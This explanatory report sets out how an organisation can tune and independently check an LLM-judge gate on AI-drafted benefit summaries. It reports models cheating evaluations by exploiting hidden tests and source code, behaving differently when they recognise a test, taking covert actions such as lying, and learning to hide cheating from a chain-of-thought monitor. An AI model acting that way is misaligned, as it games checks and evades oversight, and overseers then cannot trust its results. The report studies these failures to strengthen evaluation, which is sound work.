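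METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

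| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The treatment of cheating is an adjustable setting in the measurement, and changing it moves the result by a factor of about 24. All three rows would be the same for a model that never cheated, so studying such a model could not have shown how much this choice matters. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead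 of its rivals.

These results don't show that the model adapted to METR's score specifically. It may have learned a general habit of looking for shortcuts during training on quite different tasks. Time horizon also measures capability rather than fidelity. But METR also remarks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task probably influence how often a model cheats, which matters for governance settings. If a team compares several sets of instructions for an agent and misses some of the cheating, it will tend to choose the instructions that encourage cheating most.

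METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so open, because OpenAI had evidently been able to detect and report it. A later model that showed much less misconduct could worry METR more, because it might have become better at evading detection.

### Guessing what a test is for

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen when this is not part of the scenario. In OpenAI's o3 and newer models, such reasoning increased during some of the capabilities training, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

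In its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of what most people would expect, which is that a model behaves better than usual when it suspects a test.

The underlying study, by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved on a test called "Respecting warnings" and in similar real situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse on the test than in the real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

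A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and studied only six models.

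Even so, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in production, so OpenAI considers the test useful for comparing models. This fits the earlier point that a score doesn't have to be as good for choosing between options as for certifying one. But the gap between test and production differed by up to 27 points from one model to another, so a model could trail another by 20 points on the test and still respect warnings more often in production.

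The same effect could distort a comparison between settings. Suppose a team tests two wordings of a warning. The models infer the right aim in 60% of test runs with the first wording and 80% with the second, and infer the opposite aim in the rest. If the inference causes the difference in success, the wordings would score about 46% and 54%. The team would keep the second wording, although it might be no better in real use, where the models seldom think about tests.

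Recognising a test can also make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which special training reduced o3's covert actions, such as lying and deliberate rule-breaking, from 13.0% to 0.4%. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed statements about being tested from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such statements. Some of the improvement may therefore have been specific to tests. An office can't use a fixed correction for test awareness, because the direction of the error varies.

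How often a model mentions being tested is also an unreliable measure of how often it notices. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that it noticed less or that it revealed less of what it noticed. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

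Making tests more realistic appears to help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* evaluates a method in which a new model continues real, anonymised conversations. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of more than 1.5, while deliberately challenging prompts did so for seven. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested. This is less of a problem for the benefits office, because its agent only turns a file into a summary. If the office tunes on real past files and submits them exactly as it submits new ones, the model has little to distinguish a test from normal use.

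### What moving a threshold can change

A system can adapt to a score in at least three ways. Developers may train the model on the score, which changes its weights (the internal values that determine its behaviour). Engineers may revise the prompts until more outputs pass, without changing the weights. Or the model may detect a check and respond to it, with no change to its weights or prompts. Whether a governance setting allows any of these depends on who learns the score and what they can do with it.

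| Governance setting | Weights trained on the score | Engineers revising prompts to pass | Model recognising the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a gate that the agent never sees | Only if someone later trains on drafts that passed | Yes, once engineers have to answer for the pass rate | No new clues |
| Audit rate | Only if someone trains on the audit results | Yes, if engineers learn what auditors object to | Only if audited cases look different |
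| Number of times the agent may resubmit a draft after seeing its score | Only if someone trains on the attempts | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of a penalty in the model's training | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |

Training a model on a monitor's verdict can teach it to conceal misconduct instead of avoiding it. Moving the benefits office's threshold from 75 to 80 creates no pressure to conceal. Results about training therefore apply to the weight of a training penalty, but they are a poor argument against tuning that threshold.

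Resubmission lets an agent adapt to the score in a way that is easy to overlook. If the gate returns a score of 76 and lets the agent try again, the agent learns something about the judge model each time, much as GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. The office can mostly avoid this by sending rejected drafts straight to a human.

With an ordinary gate, the agent is most likely to adapt to the score through revisions by its engineers. A weekly report on how many drafts failed is enough to cause this, even if no one is dishonest. If an outside vendor maintains the agent and has goals of its own, this becomes the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The staff who rewrite drafts can adapt too, because the judge model also scores their work and they may learn which phrases it scores highly.

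In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a related problem in which a developer decides what to improve before an evaluator tests the result. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that covers only part of what matters, the developer has no incentive to improve anything else. Drawing the tasks at random and in secret encourages broader improvement, because the developer has to prepare for any task that might come up. But published results gradually reveal which kinds of tasks the evaluator uses. With 1,000 possible tasks and ten in each round, the model's upper limit on the resulting loss reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 100.

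New files of the same kind don't solve this, because the developer has learned what the evaluator looks for, not the answers for particular files. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of tasks it had missed. For the benefits office, that would mean asking caseworkers what recent summaries left out and adding checks for those omissions.

The office can also look for adaptation in its scores. Someone who revises the agent to clear a threshold of 80 gains most by raising the scores of drafts that would have fallen just short. If, out of every 1,000 drafts, the number scoring from 77 to 79 falls from 60 to 30 in a month while the number scoring from 80 to 82 rises from 55 to 90, somebody has probably been revising the agent to clear the threshold. The office can't tell from the scores whether those drafts are also more faithful, so caseworkers would have to compare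 some of them with the files.

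## Whether an independent check can be had

When caseworkers compare drafts with the files, the office gets a measure of fidelity that doesn't come from the judge model. This could settle much of the argument about tuning, because people who want guarding metrics kept out of tuning, those who would allow tuning on them, and those who blame the judge model could all accept a tuned gate if the board had a separate measure it could trust. But a measure may not stay separate once people act on it, and two measures that look different may be wrong in the same cases.

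### Three metrics in one search

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated research loops, in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains or prompts another model. Software runs each edited version for up to five minutes and keeps the edit if a score improves. The main experiments ran for 300 rounds on four tasks: training a small language model, teaching one to follow instructions, teaching one to solve maths problems, and improving a prompt. Each task had three metrics with different roles.

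| Metric | Role in the search | Cases in the maths task |
|---|---|---|
| In-loop | Decides whether to keep each edit | Grade-school maths problems |
| Audit | Software compares it with the in-loop metric every ten rounds and can undo recent edits | School science questions and harder maths problems |
| Blind | None; the researchers compute it once, after the run | Arithmetic word problems from another collection |

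A gain is the improvement over the starting code, and

faithfulness gap = in-loop gain − audited gain.

On the instruction task, an ordinary loop with no audit gained 8.9 points on the in-loop metric and about 4.1 on the audit metric, a gap of 4.8 points. The audit gain was 0.46 times the in-loop gain. The gap more than tripled between rounds 60 and 300.

A ratio can fall below 1 even if the loop didn't exploit its score, because getting better at grade-school maths may help less with science questions. To check this, the researchers tested edits whose value they already knew. Twelve improvements from published recipes averaged a ratio of 0.93, while eight edits designed to raise only the in-loop score averaged 0.11. This is a good way to test the check, but only one of the four tasks received both kinds of edit.

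A control experiment drew edits at random from a list made at the start, instead of guiding the search by the in-loop score. Its in-loop gain was about half that of the ordinary loop, but a larger share of that gain, 0.74 to 0.81, carried over to the audit. Multiplying gain by this ratio puts random search's audited gain at about 80% to 98% of the ordinary loop's, depending on the task. Guiding the search therefore roughly doubled the in-loop gain but added only a little to the audited gain.

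He and colleagues then tried two remedies. One used the audit metric to undo edits when the faithfulness gap became too wide. The other varied the search by favouring kinds of edit the loop had rarely used and rejecting near-copies of recent ones. The ordinary loop tended to settle into small adjustments that reliably raised its score. When the task was training a small language model, 74% of the edits it accepted by round 200 changed the learning-rate schedule or optimiser settings.

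| Method | In-loop gain, relative to the ordinary loop | Audited ratio | Blind ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Keep the version with the best audit score | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Undo edits when the gap is too wide | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| More varied edits, no audit | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| More varied edits and undoing | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The combined method almost doubled the share of the gain that carried over to the blind metric, while barely lowering the in-loop score. Varying the edits without any audit worked better than auditing alone, so auditing the result doesn't fully make up for a narrow search.

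### Why the audit metric was not fully held out

The language model that proposed the edits received no audit scores, only a fixed message without figures after each reversal. He and colleagues still call the audit metric a validation signal, not a fully held-out test, because every reversal changes what the loop tries next. They also used audit scores from the first 30 rounds to set the gap at which the software would undo edits.

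The leak was probably small. A run of 300 rounds has 30 audits, and the software undid edits 2.7 times per run on average. Three reversals can fall among 30 audits in 4,060 ways, which is about 12 bits of information. The measured results are consistent with a small leak: the blind ratio was 0.05 below the audited one for the methods that used the audit metric, and still 0.03 to 0.04 below it for the methods that never did, so most of the drop can't come from the leak.

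The gap at which the software undoes edits is itself a governance setting, and the researchers compared three values on the instruction task. The strictest had an audited ratio of 0.83, the middle one 0.80 and the loosest 0.78. This can't establish that the strictest is best, because a gate that undoes edits that do badly on the audit metric will tend to look better on that metric as it gets stricter. Similarly, the benefits office's gate raises the mean score by releasing drafts with high scores. The researchers kept the middle value as a compromise between the audited ratio and in-loop gain. To choose between the three on fidelity, they would have needed a metric that the gate doesn't use.

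The main results come from three to five runs per task. The researchers acknowledge that their blind sets are also benchmarks and may share biases with the in-loop metric. In a single longer run, the ordinary loop's audited ratio on the instruction task had fallen from 0.46 to 0.31 after 1,000 rounds, which suggests that the problem gets worse with time.

An audit took about 35 seconds, or roughly 1% of the running time when spread over ten rounds. The blind test took another 35 seconds at the end of a run lasting about 26 hours. An organisation with automated metrics therefore has little excuse not to keep one blind. The benefits office has a harder problem because its best check is a person reading a file.

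### Fitting a judge to real outcomes

If reading takes too much of the caseworkers' time, the office could make more use of their verdicts by improving the judge model with them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind, called RubricForge. A language model judged whether AI agents had completed customer-service and shopping tasks. The test environment recorded the actual outcome, such as whether the right booking was in the database.

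The method starts with general judging instructions. The model judges some labelled cases, receives the ones it got wrong with the true outcomes, and rewrites the instructions. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes on a second set of cases, froze it, and tested it on new cases. For customer service, they used 85 cases for rewriting, 26 for choosing a version and 62 for the test.

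They were mainly interested in the false-pass rate:

false-pass rate = failed tasks that the judge passed / all failed tasks.

Of the 52 failed customer-service tasks in the test, the general instructions passed nine (17.3%) and the fitted ones passed six (11.5%). That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The difference comes from three cases. In one, the booking system reported that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. If the two sets of instructions were equally good, three disagreements would all point the same way a quarter of the time. Six disagreements would all point the same way only about 3% of the time, but finding six would take about twice as many failed tasks.

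Both versions judged poorly, each recognising only two of the ten successful tasks. Even with the fitted instructions, six of the eight tasks that the judge passed had failed. A judge that rejected every task would have had a false-pass rate of zero and an accuracy of 84%, compared with 77% for the fitted version. As with refusal rates, a low false-pass rate is useful only if the judge also passes good work.

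On the shopping tasks, the fitted judge passed 22 of 47 failures and the general judge passed 23. The fitted judge ranked the results slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.41 versus 0.37), but its scores were further from the true ones, with an average error of 0.336 versus 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. An office might therefore prefer the fitted judge for choosing a setting but avoid using it to certify one.

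Real outcomes are probably a better basis for a judge than intuition about what good work looks like, but three cases are weak evidence for this method. Labels used to fit a judge also can't provide an independent test of it. If the benefits office rewrites its judge model's instructions after studying 111 caseworker verdicts, it needs new verdicts to measure how often the revised judge passes a bad summary.

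### How two measures come to share errors

A second measure is most useful for cases that the first one gets wrong, and its overall accuracy says little about those. Suppose two checks each miss a share p of unfaithful summaries, and the correlation between their misses is r. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two checks each miss 10% of unfaithful summaries and their misses are unrelated, 1% of unfaithful summaries get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The second check then catches 90% of unfaithful summaries overall, but it misses 55% of the ones that got past the first.

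*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which proposes a format for recording an AI system's claims and the evidence for them, argues that agreement between language models should count for little unless it comes with newly checked evidence. Models from different companies learn from overlapping texts, so they may agree because they absorbed the same mistake. The paper also cites a classic result that people who repeatedly average their opinions can reach a consensus whether or not it is true. Chang and Chang haven't measured how much the errors of actual models overlap, so their argument is a reason for caution but doesn't give the office a value for r.

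Measures can also share errors because they use the same input. Suppose software converts scanned letters to text and drops a faint line containing a deadline. The agent can't include the deadline, and the judge model, a program that compares dates and a caseworker who reads the converted text will all miss the omission. The reserved metric therefore has to use the original scan. Quinn and colleagues similarly warn that anyone who uses an automatic judge should check how the agent's actions are turned into the text the judge receives.

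Two measures can each correlate positively with a third and still correlate negatively with each other. In Manheim's example, height and coordination both correlate with skill at basketball, but tall people tend to be less coordinated. Suppose the judge model's score has a correlation of 0.6 with caseworkers' ratings, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with correct appeal decisions. The correlation between the judge's score and correct decisions could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so the office would have to measure it directly.

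One way to measure how often two checks miss the same errors is to plant errors in summaries, much as He and colleagues tested edits of known value. Caseworkers could take 60 summaries that they have confirmed as faithful, remove a deadline from some, and change who admitted what in others. If each check misses six of the 60 and their misses are unrelated, they should have fewer than one miss in common on average. If they have four in common, the correlation is about 0.63, and the second check is a poor backup for the first. The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

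### Training on one detector and testing the others

Two measures that start out independent may not stay that way. Participants in the 2026 debate on monitors disagreed about how far a detector that nobody trains on can be trusted while developers train on others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious there. That experiment shows what can happen to the detector used in training. Researchers can test the other detectors by training a model against one and measuring how well the rest work before and after.

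*held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, reports an experiment in which a small language model trained on programming tasks where it could cheat, with a penalty based on one detector's suspicion score. Some detectors were language models that read its output, and others were probes, simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity. In some combinations, the detectors left out of training got worse at telling cheating from honest work, even when they were of a different type from the training detector. In others they got better, particularly when the training detector was strong. The researchers say they couldn't have predicted the direction of these effects between probes and language-model detectors.

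The experiment used one model and one environment, with few runs per combination, so the individual results are very uncertain. It still shows that leaving a detector out of training doesn't guarantee that the detector will keep working.

It also distinguishes two ways a detector can fail. Suppose a check gives faithful summaries an average of 85 and unfaithful ones an average of 75, both with a standard deviation of five points. A pass mark of 80 lets through 16% of the unfaithful summaries. If engineers revise the agent and both averages rise by five points, the same pass mark lets through 50%. The check still separates the two groups as well as before, so raising the pass mark to 85 restores the 16%. But if the averages converge at 80, no pass mark can separate the groups. The Aether experiment tentatively found that the first kind of failure, a shift in scores, carried over to other detectors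 more than the second, a loss of separation. An office may therefore be able to restore a check by recalibrating it on new labelled cases.

Moving a threshold doesn't train anything, so this effect shouldn't occur when the benefits office only tunes its gate. It could occur after engineers revise the agent. The office could test for it by planting new errors in the revised agent's summaries and scoring those summaries with every check it has. Testing more often gives earlier warning, but if engineers keep revising the agent until its score on the reserved check looks good, they are tuning on that check.

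### A procedure for the benefits office

Suppose the office handles 20,000 files a year and judge-model scores cost almost nothing. Suppose also that rewriting a draft takes half an hour of a caseworker's time, which costs $20, and that comparing a draft thoroughly with its file takes the same. The office could then tune its gate as follows.

1. State the goal and the acceptable loss before anyone sees a score. For example, at most 2% of the drafts that go out without a rewrite may contain a serious error, meaning one that could change an appeal, and staff may rewrite at most a fifth of all drafts. If 16,000 drafts a year go out unrewritten, this accepts up to 320 serious errors, and the board should decide whether it can defend that number. Manheim warns that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing, so the board should also settle any disagreement about what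 counts as serious.

2. Ask staff how they would cheat each measure. Manheim calls this pre-gaming. If engineers say that they would quote the file at length, the office can limit the length of summaries before anyone has a reason to try it.

3. Fix the rules that no score can override. Chang and Chang keep such hard gates out of the score that a system optimises. In their invented example, a planner wants to send a rescue boat through a flooded channel, and a model predicts success with a score of 0.92. But the conditions are unlike those the model can reliably predict, so a fixed rule holds the boat back until a drone has inspected the channel. The benefits office could require every date and amount in a summary to appear in the file, and have a caseworker read the whole file whenever payments could stop. Nobody may relax these rules to improve the fidelity score. A fixed rule can still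 pass false information, such as a wrong date that is also wrong in the converted text.

4. Tune on one set of cases. The office lists its nine thresholds, scores each of them once on the same 250 files, and picks the highest mean among those that meet the limit on rewriting. Staff have to rewrite all 250 drafts to make the comparison, which costs $5,000.

5. Check the winner on 250 fresh files. If the gate holds back a fifth of the drafts, staff rewrite 50 of them for $1,000. With a standard deviation of eight points between summaries, luck should explain a fall of one or two points in the mean. A fall of more than about 2.5 points suggests another cause, such as a change in the files. The office reports the fresh figure to the board, not the tuning figure.

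6. Check again with a reserved metric. Caseworkers who had no part in the tuning read 313 randomly chosen drafts that the gate would release without a rewrite, and compare them with the original scans. They don't see the judge model's scores. The gate passes if they find at most two serious errors. The office mixes in 40 drafts with planted errors to find out how much the readers miss. Together these readings cost about $7,060.

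7. Log every setting, including the failures. The log records who tried what, when, on which files and with what result, and nobody may delete an entry. The board can then see whether a gate passed at the first attempt or the ninth. Chang and Chang apply a similar rule to AI systems, which may not make a lasting change without a record of the claim and evidence behind it.

8. Retire a check once it has guided a revision. If the readers find that the agent overlooks handwritten notes, and engineers fix this, the files they read become tuning data. The next approval needs a new random sample.

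The whole procedure costs about $13,000, or 65 cents for each of the 20,000 files the office handles in a year. Reading all of them would cost $400,000.

### What the reading can establish

Reading a smaller sample would take less work, but more good gates would fail. In every row of this table, a gate with a true serious-error rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Drafts read | Serious errors allowed | Cost | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
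|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | $2,980 | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | $4,720 | 67% |
| 313 | 2 | $6,260 | 79% |

These figures assume that the readers notice every serious error. If they catch only 90% of the planted errors, the office should read about 350 drafts instead of 313. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A gate at the 2% limit has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. Reading about 385 drafts per attempt brings this chance back to 5% and costs $7,700 each time.

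The sample has to include drafts that the gate releases, because only those can contain errors it missed. Suppose the gate holds back 200 of 1,000 drafts, and the staff who rewrite them find 40 serious errors. That count takes no extra work and makes the gate look successful, but it would be the same however many errors were in the 800 released drafts. If readers check 313 of the released drafts and find two serious errors, the 800 probably contain about five, and the gate has missed roughly 11% of all serious errors. If the error rate among released drafts is 5% instead, they contain 40 serious errors, and the gate has missed half.

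Comparing the two groups also shows when a gate does nothing for fidelity. In the earlier example, where the judge model's scores were unrelated to fidelity, the gate still raised the mean score on fresh files. But caseworkers would have found serious errors equally often in the drafts it held back and the ones it released.

### When no outcome evidence exists

For some safeguards, nobody can supply the verdicts this procedure needs. An agent that acts on a user's wishes raises the calibration paradox, and a new service may have no past cases. Fitting a judge to outcomes doesn't help either. Quinn and colleagues point out that their method leaves the general instructions unchanged when there are no labelled cases.

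An organisation can still test whether its score responds to the right things. Chang and Chang propose two tests that need no correct answers. The first is to remove decisive evidence and check that the verdict changes. The second is to change only the wording and check that the verdict stays the same. The benefits office could delete the most important fact from each of 100 summaries and rescore them. If the score falls for only 40, the judge model is mostly measuring something else, and changing the threshold won't fix that. If it falls for all 100, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show the board what share of real summaries are faithful. Chang and Chang say that such measures capture stability and responsiveness, not truth.

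Until it has better evidence, the organisation should choose the threshold by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it. It should then leave the threshold alone, because moving it to raise an untested score doesn't guarantee a better gate. It should also tell the board that nobody has validated the setting. Chang and Chang's format includes a "defer" verdict for such cases, which must specify the missing evidence and what would supply it.

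An organisation can often produce the evidence for an independent check itself. A benefits office with no past cases could have caseworkers read both the summary and the file for its first 300 appeals. At $20 per appeal, this would cost $6,000 and give the office its first labelled cases, and none of those appeals would depend on an unchecked summary. For an agent that carries out errands, the organisation could compare the results with what users wrote down beforehand, ideally starting with tasks that are easy to undo.

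Later checks should use cases drawn at random after the work is done, so that nobody can prepare for them. Manheim lists secrecy and randomisation among the defences against gaming, but he warns that secrecy can make a measure seem unfair and damage trust. The office can avoid most of this harm by telling staff how it draws the sample and what the readers look for, and keeping secret only which cases it will pick.
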